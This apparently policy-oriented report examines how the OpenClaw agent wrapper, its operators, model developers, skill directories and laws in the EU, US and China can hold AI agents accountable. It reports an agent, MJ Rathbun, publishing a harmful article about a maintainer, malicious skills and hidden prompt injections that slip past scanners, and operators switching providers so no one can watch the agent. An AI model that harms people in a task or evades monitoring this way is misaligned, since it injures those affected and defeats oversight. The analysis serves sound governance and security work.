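*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) warns that the model can take blame that belongs to people. This reverses what the researcher Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", where a human operator takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. MJ Rathbun is an example, because for six days the program was the only visible culprit.

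In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) drew up 20 conditions under which accountability cannot work, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw. For example, it has hundreds of contributors but no designated owner, and nobody has to register an agent before running it. They acknowledge that they picked an unusually autonomous system, which may partly explain the high count.

Their analysis is convincing on how hard it was to find anyone to hold to account, but less convincing on whether such a person existed. They note that OpenClaw has no central switch to turn off every agent, but MJ Rathbun's operator could turn off their own agent without one. One person had set the goal, granted the accounts, heard about the damage and kept the agent running, and the main obstacle to holding that person to account was their anonymity.

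The technology site Ars Technica published an article about Shambaugh's case with quotations from him that an AI had made up. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. That mistake also involved a model, a company and several people, but readers knew whom to complain to. Shared responsibility is less of an obstacle to accountability when at least one of the people involved can be identified.

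The problem seems more serious for the retired teacher. If her agent deletes the wrong files, there may be no single person who intended the deletion, foresaw it and could have prevented it. Shavit and colleagues recommend that at least one person or organisation be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. Deciding whom to hold responsible in this way doesn't require finding somebody who acted deliberately in the full sense.

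### Whether hobbyists still matter

People would probably still have agents if every hobbyist had stopped in 2023, because the big developers now sell their own. Their customers get the model and the wrapper from the same company. That company took the step from predictor to agent before customers signed up, and it had test results, lawyers and the option of not releasing the product.

Steinberger's prototype came before the laboratories' similar assistants, so hobbyists may have changed when such assistants appeared, but the laboratories might have built theirs anyway. Nobody knows what share of today's agents run in hobbyists' wrappers.

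The remaining difference is how much the developer can see and control. Anthropic supplies both the model and the wrapper for Claude Code and can change the approval system for everyone who updates. MJ Rathbun's operator used OpenClaw to switch between companies' models so that no one company could see everything the agent did, and an operator with an open-weights model can run an agent without involving a developer at all. Hobbyists' wrappers therefore affect whether anyone besides the operator can watch agents more than they affect whether agents exist.

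Some operators are giving up part of that independence because running an agent is a chore. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) quotes one user who stopped running OpenClaw at home and moved to a managed hosting service, and who said that afterward "my weekends came back". The user still sets the goals, but a hosting company now runs the machine and can turn it off.

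## What companies and platforms can do about wrapper authors and operators

Even an operator who runs an agent at home depends on those who supply the model, publish the wrapper and its skills, and run the sites where the agent acts. Each of these parties sees some of what the agent does and can refuse to take part. Operators can get around most of these refusals, though some are far easier to get around than others.

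### What a model developer controls

When an agent calls a model through its developer's API, the developer receives the whole prompt, including the goal, the wrapper's instructions, the list of tools and the results of earlier actions. It also knows whose account is paying. It doesn't see what happens on the operator's computer unless the wrapper includes it in a later request, and it doesn't see requests sent to other companies.

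A model's developer can refuse requests, suspend accounts, ban certain uses in its terms, raise prices, or object to a wrapper's name that is too close to one of its own. Anthropic tried several of these measures on OpenClaw and its users in 2026.

### Anthropic and OpenClaw

The dispute started because Clawdbot sounded like Claude and its lobster mascot, Clawd, had the same name as Claude Code's logo. In late January Anthropic emailed Steinberger to ask him to change the name. He wrote that the renaming "wasn't my decision" and that he was not allowed to just drop the "d", according to Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic 'forced' him to rename the viral AI agent*. Three days earlier he had said on a podcast that he had looked the name up and found no trademark.

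Clawdbot's creator was friendlier about the renaming request elsewhere. Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic was 'really nice' in renaming email* quotes him saying that the company "didn't send their lawyers", which doesn't quite match his later blog post about a polite request from Anthropic's lawyers. Business Today's *Why viral AI assistant Clawdbot was forced to become MoltBot* (2026) reports that the mascot became Molty. After the renaming, the program worked as before and could still call Claude.

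A Claude subscription has a flat monthly price, and operators found they could log OpenClaw in with one and leave it running all day. The Chinese publication 字母榜 reports in *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026) that Anthropic first cut off OpenClaw and several other outside wrappers by changing a setting on its servers. In mid-February, Anthropic revised its terms to restrict subscription logins to Claude Code and Claude.ai. Users found the rule confusing. Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* describes new documentation that banned these logins in any other tool, after which Anthropic said nothing was changing.

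On 4 April Anthropic stopped subscriptions from covering outside wrappers, starting with OpenClaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin tried to negotiate but got only a week's delay. Operators could still run OpenClaw on Claude through an API key or by buying "extra usage", both billed by use. Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee and offered up to 30% off prepaid extra usage.

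Anthropic's stated reasons were cost and capacity. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* adds that heavy agent use can leave less capacity for everyone else.

This is plausible. An OpenClaw agent with 50,000 tokens in its session can use 2.4 million input tokens a day on heartbeats alone. At $3 per million, the April price of Claude Sonnet 4.6, that is $7.20 a day, or about $216 a month, compared with $200 for Anthropic's Max subscription. Discounts for text the model has recently read would lower the figure. The Next Web also reports an estimate of $1,000 to $5,000 a day for a single agent, which must describe extreme cases, since $1,000 would buy 333 million input tokens at the Sonnet price.

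Rivalry may have played a part too. Seven weeks earlier, Steinberger had announced that he was joining OpenAI. He accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open source. But Anthropic said the restriction would extend to all outside wrappers, and its earlier blocks seem to have started before he left.

Anthropic soon relaxed the ban. On 21 April, ClawdBytes' *Anthropic says OpenClaw-style Claude CLI usage is allowed again* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff had told OpenClaw it could again run through a subscriber's copy of Claude Code. The permission was informal, and OpenClaw's documentation, as quoted by the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC, treats such use as approved "unless Anthropic publishes a new policy".

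In May, Anthropic announced that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside wrappers, so agents would no longer draw on the same allowance as chats. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* describes subscribers calling this "gaslighting" and saying they would switch to Codex, while OpenAI offered new business customers two months of Codex for free. The credit was due to start on 15 June. According to 字母榜, Anthropic paused the plan that day, two hours after announcing that it had begun.

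The pause was still in force in the autumn. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) includes a June notice that outside apps still draw on a subscription's ordinary limits and a 7 October update that adds monthly API credits. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* sets these at $100 or $200 for Max subscribers and nothing for the cheaper Pro plan. An operator can presumably spend them on OpenClaw, which accepts API keys. At $7.20 a day, $100 would cover about two weeks of heartbeats.

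Other wrappers may have fared worse. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) recounts logging in to Pi with a Claude subscription in July, seeing a warning that outside wrappers are "billed per token", and finding that this was true. The difference may be due to how the wrappers connect to Claude. OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic* describes reusing a Claude Code login through Anthropic's own program on the same computer, whereas Pi was using the login directly.

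Anthropic had considerable leverage over OpenClaw, a project it didn't own. One announcement changed what thousands of people paid. OpenClaw's maintainers now warn operators that Anthropic can change its billing "without an OpenClaw release", and on the same page they list subscriptions from OpenAI, Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI that would also work. Competition probably helps explain why Anthropic backed down twice in three months, though the company may also have had more computing capacity by then.

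The episode is weak evidence about whether a developer could restrain dangerous agents, because Anthropic wasn't trying to. It kept selling the same models to the same people for use in the same wrappers, at a higher price. A higher price discourages long runs, such as sorting invoices all night, more than short ones that may be riskier, such as writing a single cruel article.

To cut off a wrapper for safety reasons, a model developer would have to block it on the paid API too, where the developer has to work out from the requests which wrapper sent them. OpenClaw's standard instructions are probably easy to recognise, but anyone can edit them.

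### Open weights and switching

The best public data on which models OpenClaw calls comes from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to hundreds of models from different companies. In May 2026, OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* (2026) ranked Claude models third and fifth, and Claude accounted for 23% of the tokens that went to the top 20 models. In OpenRouter's November list, the highest Claude model was thirteenth and Claude's share of the top-20 tokens was 2%, while StepFun's Step 5 Preview alone had half. In early December, OpenRouter's live page for OpenClaw, which counts 504 models in use, listed no Claude model in the top ten.

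Price probably explains much of this. The idle agent that costs $7.20 a day on Sonnet 4.6 would cost about 1.5 cents on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at its November price of $0.006 per million input tokens.

These figures don't show that OpenClaw's users have abandoned Claude. OpenRouter's data leave out people who log in with a subscription, use an Anthropic API key directly or run a model at home, and some Claude users may have gone back to their subscriptions once Anthropic allowed it. The lists also count tokens, so one agent that runs constantly can outweigh hundreds of occasional users.

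OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that open-weights models handled 31% of all tokens on the platform in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. People seem willing to pay for closed models on some tasks, so losing access to them would still hurt.

An open-weights model on OpenRouter usually runs in a company's data centre, where the company can see the prompts and close the account. But OpenRouter counts 131 companies that run models for its customers, and several may offer the same model. Suppose each company would turn away a particular operator 90% of the time, independently of the others. An operator who tries ten companies has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being refused by all ten. Sharing a list of banned customers could help, at least until the operator signs up under another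 name. An operator with a good graphics card can also run a model on their own computer, without using any of these companies.

A developer of closed models can still withhold its newest abilities from dangerous operators by refusing to serve them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can complete tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can. If that gap persists, refusing service delays an operator by only a few months, though that could be enough time to fix a particular security hole.

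### Defaults and isolation

A wrapper's maintainers see bug reports, proposed changes and download counts, but they don't see agents at work. They have the most influence through the default settings. They also write the warnings and decide how far to isolate the agent from the rest of the computer.

OpenClaw's maintainers have been more willing to fix bugs than to tighten defaults. They left version 2.0's sandbox off by default, but after the Trail of Bits audit they released fixes in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, according to ClawBeat. Operators who stay on an older release are still running software with the flaws.

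Nobody seems to have measured whether any of OpenClaw's defaults or warnings reduced accidents. The maintainers could test the sandbox by turning it on for a random half of new installations and asking consenting operators to report deleted files, leaked passwords and how soon they switched the sandbox off. How soon they switched it off matters because operators may not keep a safe default that annoys them.

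### Vetting skills

OpenClaw's maintainers have made many more changes to the skill directory, ClawHub, which started with almost no barrier to publishing. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill by uploading one file, without proving who they were. By 5 February 2026, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Such accounts are easy to close, but under those rules an attacker could open new ones for free and publish again after a week.

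That month ClawHub began sending every skill to VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub approves a skill with a benign result, adds a warning to a suspicious one but leaves it available, and blocks downloads of a malicious one. It also rescans every active skill daily, in case a harmless one has turned harmful. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that the maintainers acknowledged the scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a well-hidden prompt injection might get through.

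ClawHub later added two more scanners. One searches for dangerous patterns in code and text, and the other, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, looks for risky instructions. A language model uses the scan results to give a final verdict. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by people who work at OpenClaw's foundation or NVIDIA, examined 67,453 skills that had been through this process. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills with a final verdict of malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills with a final verdict of suspicious.

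Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things, so a directory needs several. That seems right, but disagreement alone can't show how often the scanners are correct. The final verdict can't show this either, because the model that gives it has seen the scanners' results.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the scanners with human judgment. Two experienced reviewers read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed the ones they disagreed on. They decided that 69 deserved a flag, meaning that a person should look more closely, not necessarily that the skill was malicious. The best scanner caught an estimated 61% of such skills and the worst 22%.

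These estimates cover a pool of 276 skills that had not changed since March and for which every file was available, not the whole directory. They probably also exclude the most obvious malware, which ClawHub should already have blocked. Still, a scanner that misses two in five of the skills that worry a careful reader can't replace careful reading, and few people are doing that reading. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of listings had no stars or comments, and that 85% of listings with readable text mentioned a sensitive power, such as running commands or using passwords.

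Vetting blocks some malicious skills, but nobody has shown how much safer it has made the people who install them. Koi Security found that 12% of skills were malicious in early February, and the final verdicts in Koc and colleagues' data from late May put the share at 0.3%. The difference doesn't measure the effect of vetting, because Koi did its own investigation, while the 0.3% comes from ClawHub's automated checks of its own directory. The directory had also grown more than twentyfold, so the same few hundred malicious skills would be a much smaller share. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a new detector that found 262 previously unreported malicious skills, confirmed by manual checks, in ClawHub and two other directories with security checks.

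In the same data, ClawHub's process judged 25,504 skills suspicious, or 38% of the total. If each one carries a warning, people will see warnings so often that they may learn to ignore them, as seems to happen with approval prompts.

ClawHub can act quickly when a problem is easy to define. In June a security company found 23 skills whose names falsely suggested they came from OpenClaw or ClawHub. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news item, reports that ClawHub tightened its naming rules the same day and had removed all 23 within two days. Nobody had found malicious code in them. Removing a listing doesn't necessarily remove the skill from computers that already have it, and operators can install skills from elsewhere.

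### Code hosts

GitHub can remove a wrapper's repository, and npm can stop offering it for download. Either step would inconvenience new users, but existing agents would keep running because an installed wrapper doesn't need the site it was downloaded from.

Removing OpenClaw from GitHub also wouldn't remove every copy of the code. The Next Web reported that OpenClaw had 47,700 forks (copies under other GitHub accounts) by early March. GitHub could delete those too, but not the copies on people's own computers, each of which may contain the project's full history. OpenClaw's licence allows anyone to republish it. When GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, in October 2020 after a complaint from the American record industry, users posted new copies, some on GitHub itself. GitHub restored the original the following month.

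Removal works better against something that has to stay in one place. GitHub can suspend an agent's account, which stops the agent from submitting code there, and GitHub's terms require a human to take responsibility for any automated account. Removal works only partly against malicious skills, because copies can remain elsewhere. Koc and colleagues cite research on Python packages which found that malicious ones could still be downloaded from mirror sites after they were discovered. Taking a malicious skill out of the main directory still helps, because fewer people are likely to come across the copies.

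### Rules at the places where agents act

A site can refuse an agent regardless of its model or wrapper, so entry rules are the control that depends least on the operator's set-up. Matplotlib rejected code from the agent MJ Rathbun under its rule about human involvement, which it could apply because the agent's website described it as an agent. But matplotlib had no control over the agent's blog, where the article about Shambaugh appeared.

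An agent is harder to refuse when it doesn't identify itself as one. Moltbook had the reverse problem, since it couldn't tell whether its "agents" were people. A site doesn't need to detect agents if it applies the same rule to everyone, such as a limit on posts per day, a waiting period for new accounts, or the human consent that Shavit and colleagues suggested for buying plane tickets. Such rules also inconvenience people, and a volunteer project that makes newcomers prove who they are will probably lose some of them.

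### Identifiers and activity records

Sites could set rules for agents more easily if honest agents identified themselves, and victims could complain more easily if they knew whom to contact. Alan Chan, an AI governance researcher, has written three papers with different co-authors on how this might be done.

*Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), considers three measures. An agent identifier shows that an agent took an action, and possibly which agent and whose. Real-time monitoring checks for dangerous behaviour and can stop it. An activity log keeps a record for investigators. Each measure can be more or less intrusive. For example, an identifier might reveal only that an AI is involved, or it might include the operator's name.

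*IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), compares these identifiers to those of aircraft. An aircraft's registration identifies one plane and leads to information about every plane of that type. An AI system's ID would belong to one instance, such as a single session, and anyone dealing with that instance could look up its safety certificates or find out whom to ask to shut it down. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think IDs are most worthwhile for agents that can do a lot of harm, such as those that move money or contact people.

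*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), covers the shared systems that would have to exist outside the agent, including ways to tie an agent to a legally accountable person or company, report incidents, and undo an agent's actions.

Suppose that GitHub had required such an identifier from MJ Rathbun. It might have worked like this:

1. The operator proves their identity to a registration service, which gives the agent a digital key.
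2. The agent signs each submission with the key. Shambaugh can check that an accountable person is behind it but doesn't learn the person's name.
3. When the article appears, Shambaugh complains to the service, which passes the complaint on. If the operator ignores it, the service cancels the key, and GitHub stops accepting the agent's work.
4. An investigator asks for the agent's log, which shows whether the operator ordered the article.

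The operator could rewrite the log before handing it over. To guard against this, the agent could send the service a hash of each entry as it is made. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if the text does. The service could then detect later edits without being able to read the log.

The most obvious objection is privacy. A personal assistant's log may contain its operator's email, health and financial information, and Moltbook's open database shows that a central store of such data can be exposed. Chan, Ezell and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also the risk that whoever controls the records gains too much power. Hashes and hidden names help, but somebody still has to know who the operator is.

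A more serious difficulty is that registration would be voluntary. Careful operators would register, while somebody planning harassment would skip the identifier and have the agent pose as a person. A site could therefore learn something from an identifier but could conclude nothing from a missing one. Chan, Kolt and colleagues expect that sites and customers would want IDs and could encourage them by giving registered agents better access. That should bring in operators who want the access, but to keep out unregistered agents, a site would have to ask visitors without an agent's ID to prove that they are human. This brings back the privacy problem, even for people who don't use agents.

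Agents that run at home are the hardest to govern. A company that hosts agents can attach the identifiers and keep the logs, but a hobbyist with an open-weights model can turn both off. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest relying on the providers of tools and services that agents use, and on the companies that supply computing power. Those companies might notice thousands of agents in a data centre, but they can't see one on a Mac mini at home. Service providers have a better chance, because even an agent at home has to log in somewhere to send an email or spend money.

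### The levers compared

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Prompts, replies and payments for its own models | Accounts, kinds of use, cheap access, a confusing name | Requests to other companies' models |
| Company hosting an open-weights model | Prompts, replies and payments of its customers | Accounts | Operators who switch hosts or run the model at home |
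| Wrapper maintainers | Bug reports, proposed changes, downloads | Unsafe defaults in new releases | Forks, old installations, operators who change the settings |
| Skill directory | The text and files of every listed skill | Skills it recognises as malicious, misleading names | Well-hidden instructions, skills from elsewhere |
| Code host | Public code and activity on its site | Projects and accounts on its site | Copies elsewhere, agents already running |
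| Site where the agent acts | What each account does there | Posts, purchases and logins on that site | Agents that pass as people, anything done on other sites |
| Registration service for agents (proposed) | Who registered each agent | Use of the identifier | Agents that never register |

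## What the law can do about wrapper authors and operators

A company can close an operator's account, but it can't make the operator pay for damage an agent has already done. A court can, and regulators can fine people for breaking a rule before anybody gets hurt. How far either can go depends on what a person does with a wrapper, so it helps to follow four people who are involved with the same one:

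- An author writes the wrapper in the evenings and publishes it on GitHub under an open-source licence, for free.
- A home operator downloads it to sort email and run errands online.
- A seller runs it on rented servers for customers who pay €10 a month.
- A firm uses it at work, first to summarise documents and later to rank job applicants.

### Models and systems in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems, and it doesn't define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that both sets of rules apply when an agent runs on another company's model. The model developer is responsible for the model, and the agent's provider is responsible for the system. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes much the same view, but calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary".

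Model developers must keep technical documentation, provide information to the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A wrapper author who calls Claude through an API could do little of this, because only Anthropic knows how it trained Claude.

The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain when someone who modifies another company's model takes on these duties. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the modifier becomes a model provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained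 with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A wrapper that only sends text to a model uses no training compute and leaves the model unchanged, so none of the four people is a model provider unless that person also retrains the model.

Training compute seems like the right measure for paperwork, but it is a poor guide to risk. An adapted set-up raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by up to 37 points, and a measure of training compute would not include any of that gain.

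The Act takes some account of wrappers in its rules for model developers. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards classing it as a systemic risk, and that the developers of such models must consider how people might use them in agents.

### Free software and personal use

The wrapper author's most obvious protection under the EU AI Act is an open-source licence. Article 2, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), another law firm's guide, calls the exclusion "surprisingly limited". The exclusion doesn't apply to systems for high-risk uses or to those that fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. The transparency rules cover systems that talk to people or generate text, and nearly every agent does both.

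The author has two better arguments. The first is that a system is "placed on the market" only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, which a hobbyist with no business behind the project arguably doesn't do. The second is that a wrapper without a model may be only a component. *Recital 89*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says that people who publish free and open-source tools should not have to meet the requirements for companies along the supply chain, and only encourages them to document their work.

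Both arguments get weaker when an author makes money from the code. Under the European Commission's *Recital 103*, an open-source component loses its exemptions if its author charges for it, sells technical support for it, or uses people's personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Putting the code in a public repository doesn't count as making money from it. An author who sells support to a dozen customers could therefore lose an exemption that an unpaid author with a hundred thousand users keeps.

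The Act also has an exclusion for home operators. It calls somebody who uses an AI system a "deployer", and Article 2 lifts deployers' duties from people using AI for a "purely personal non-professional activity". *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states that the Act does not affect private use.

However, "purely personal" may be narrower than it sounds. EU data-protection law has a similar exception, and in Lindqvist (2003) the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exception didn't cover a woman who wrote about her parish colleagues on a public website. If courts read the AI Act the same way, an agent that sorts its operator's email would be exempt, but one that blogs about strangers might not be.

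The personal exclusion may not cover a home operator who also writes the wrapper. It mentions only deployers, and the Act can treat someone who builds a system for their own use as its provider. A regulator seems unlikely to pursue anyone over this, but the text doesn't rule it out.

### Transparency now, high-risk rules later

The seller can't rely on any of these exclusions. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. They have also had to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

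Marking plain text is hard for someone who only writes the wrapper. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the more advanced methods slightly change which words the model picks, which happens inside the model. The marking rule doesn't apply directly to model developers, although Anthropic now offers such a watermark. A seller whose agents run on an open-weights model may have to add one without help. An official code of practice exempts texts of 200 tokens or fewer, which would cover most of what an agent sends over WhatsApp.

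For a small company, the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower. A seller with 500 customers and a yearly turnover of €60,000 could therefore be fined at most €1,800. An authority could also order the seller to withdraw the service, which would probably worry the seller more than the fine.

The seller would deal with a national authority, since the European Union's 27 countries share supervision of agents built on another company's model. If the same company or group provides both model and system, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, the EU's amendments to the Act generally give supervision to the Commission's AI Office, a single specialist body.

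The firm's duties depend on what it does with the agent. Since the July amendments, it has to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level. Using the agent to summarise documents adds few other duties. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* points out that the use changes if the same summariser is connected to hiring records and asked to rank applicants, and recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

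The firm could then count as the provider of a high-risk system, because it changed the purpose of a general one. A provider has to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, so the exemption may not help much with a wrapper that changes as often as OpenClaw.

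OpenClaw would probably have trouble meeting the high-risk rules. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents can't currently comply if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace, and an OpenClaw agent can rewrite the file that contains its instructions. The firm could lock the file and record every change to it.

The Act's bans can apply even to open-source systems. From 2 December 2026, the July amendments also ban systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a system not intended for this only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions.

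People outside Europe can also fall under the Act if somebody uses their system's output in the EU. This could in principle include an American seller whose customer's agent posts something that Europeans read. Slaughter and May quote Commission guidance that incidental or unforeseeable use shouldn't be enough on its own, but find it unclear how a provider would prove that a use was unforeseeable.

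### Compensation and security rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets out who must compensate victims of some kinds of harm, which the AI Act doesn't do. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product causes harm, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless.

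If a bug in the seller's agent deletes a customer's family photographs, the customer can claim for the loss, because the directive covers the destruction of private data as well as injury and damage to private property. If the case is too technical for the customer to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The seller can't exclude this liability in the terms of service. If the agent deletes the firm's customer database, the firm can't claim under the directive, which excludes data used for professional purposes. The directive also doesn't cover damage to reputation.

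The author isn't liable, because the directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A seller who builds a commercial product on the author's code is liable even if the defect was in that code, and so has a good reason to check free code before selling it.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, also exempts unpaid authors. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, including shipping products with secure default settings. That would be a significant change for anyone selling a program based on OpenClaw, which ships with its sandbox off. The Act may not cover a seller whose customers only use a website, because it applies to online services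 mainly when they are part of a product that people install or buy.

The Cyber Resilience Act also covers organisations that support free software without selling it, which it calls open-source software stewards. OpenClaw's foundation looks like one, because companies such as Microsoft build products on OpenClaw's code. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities, but it doesn't face fines and doesn't have to provide secure defaults. So although the foundation is in the best position to change the defaults for everyone, the legal duty to provide secure ones falls on companies that sell products built on its code.

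### American courts and the autonomy defence

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, so a victim there relies mainly on older law. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, adjusts that law slightly by barring a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That wording seems broad enough to cover all four people.

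Under AB 316, the victim still has to prove the rest of the claim, and the defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that other people share the blame. The law also may not change many results, because the defence it removes was already weak. In 2024, Air Canada in effect argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own bad advice, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

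Most accidents with agents would lead to a negligence claim. The victim has to show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the harm. A home operator who gives an agent a shared bank login and turns off approval has probably been careless. If an employee does the same at work, the firm is normally liable for the employee's carelessness.

The firm isn't automatically liable for the agent's mistakes, because American law doesn't treat a computer program as an agent in the legal sense. If everyone involved took reasonable care and the agent still caused harm, the victim may get no compensation.

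Suing a wrapper's author is harder than suing its operator. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but a stranger the agent harms never accepted the licence. That person would still have to show that the author owed them a duty, and that the author's code, not the operator's choices, caused the harm. The strongest case would probably involve a dangerous default that the author knew about and could easily have changed.

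Defamation law fits attacks like MJ Rathbun's article better than negligence does, but the victim has to prove that the publisher was at fault. Carelessness is usually enough if the victim is a private person, but a public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A court might count somebody well known in their field as a public figure on that subject. An operator who never reads what the agent posts can say that they had no doubts about it. AB 316 doesn't help the victim here, because the operator is denying fault rather than blaming the AI's autonomy.

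A false statement alone may not be enough for a victim to win, as an early case about a chatbot shows. A journalist using ChatGPT received a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and in 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Someone who reads an agent's article on a public blog may have seen no such warning.

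Someone who doesn't know the operator's name can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a website or internet provider to identify the account holder. Many American courts first require evidence that the claim has merit, to protect anonymous speech. The process can identify the operator if they signed up with real details, but it takes time and money.

The federal government has mostly worked on voluntary standards. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, asked the public how to secure agents against problems such as prompt injection. The following month NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Even when standards are voluntary, courts often look at accepted practice to decide what reasonable care means. A standard that recommended a sandbox would make it harder for a seller to defend leaving one out.

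### China's notices and subsidies

In March 2026, within weeks of the OpenClaw craze, Chinese authorities sent notices warning government bodies, state-run companies and large banks not to install it on office computers. The same month, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published advice for everyone else, known as the "six dos and six don'ts". It recommended using the latest official version, giving the agent as few permissions as possible, keeping it off the open internet and being careful with skills.

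Meanwhile, local governments such as Wuxi's were offering people money to build on OpenClaw. These policies conflict less than they seem to, because an agent that leaks a bank's records is a problem for the state, while local governments hoped new companies would bring growth.

A bank can enforce the notices with little effort because it knows who its employees are and can check their computers. The advice has no such force for a home operator, who may never have read it. The seller is bound by China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which set rules for services offered to the public, including rules on content and personal data. The measures don't apply to a firm that uses a model only internally.

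### The four people compared

| Law or guidance | Author of a free wrapper | Home operator | Seller | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably outside if the project is non-commercial | Outside for purely personal use | Transparency duties since August 2026 | Light duties now; high-risk duties from December 2027 if it ranks applicants |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Outside if non-commercial | Can claim for private losses | Liable for defects without proof of carelessness | Can't claim for business losses |
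| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Outside; a supporting foundation has light duties | No duties | Secure defaults from December 2027 if it sells a covered product | No duties as a user |
| California's AB 316 | Can't blame the AI's autonomy | The same | The same | The same |
| US negligence and defamation law | Hard to sue | Liable if at fault | Liable if at fault | Liable if it or its employees are at fault |
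| US federal agent standards | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Chinese measures on OpenClaw and generative AI | Security advice | Security advice | Rules for public AI services | Restrictions on state bodies and banks |

### Whom to regulate

Most of the duties in the table fall on the seller and the firm, and very few on the author. That may be a gap or a sensible choice, depending partly on what else could work.

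Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare the options for regulating downstream developers, by which they mean anybody who modifies another organisation's model. Unlike the EU's guidelines, they count wrapping as a modification, and their example is AutoGPT. They argue that rules for model developers alone can fail, because somebody else can make a model more capable after the developer has tested it. They cite a study of ways to improve a finished model, including wrappers. Most of the improvements raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

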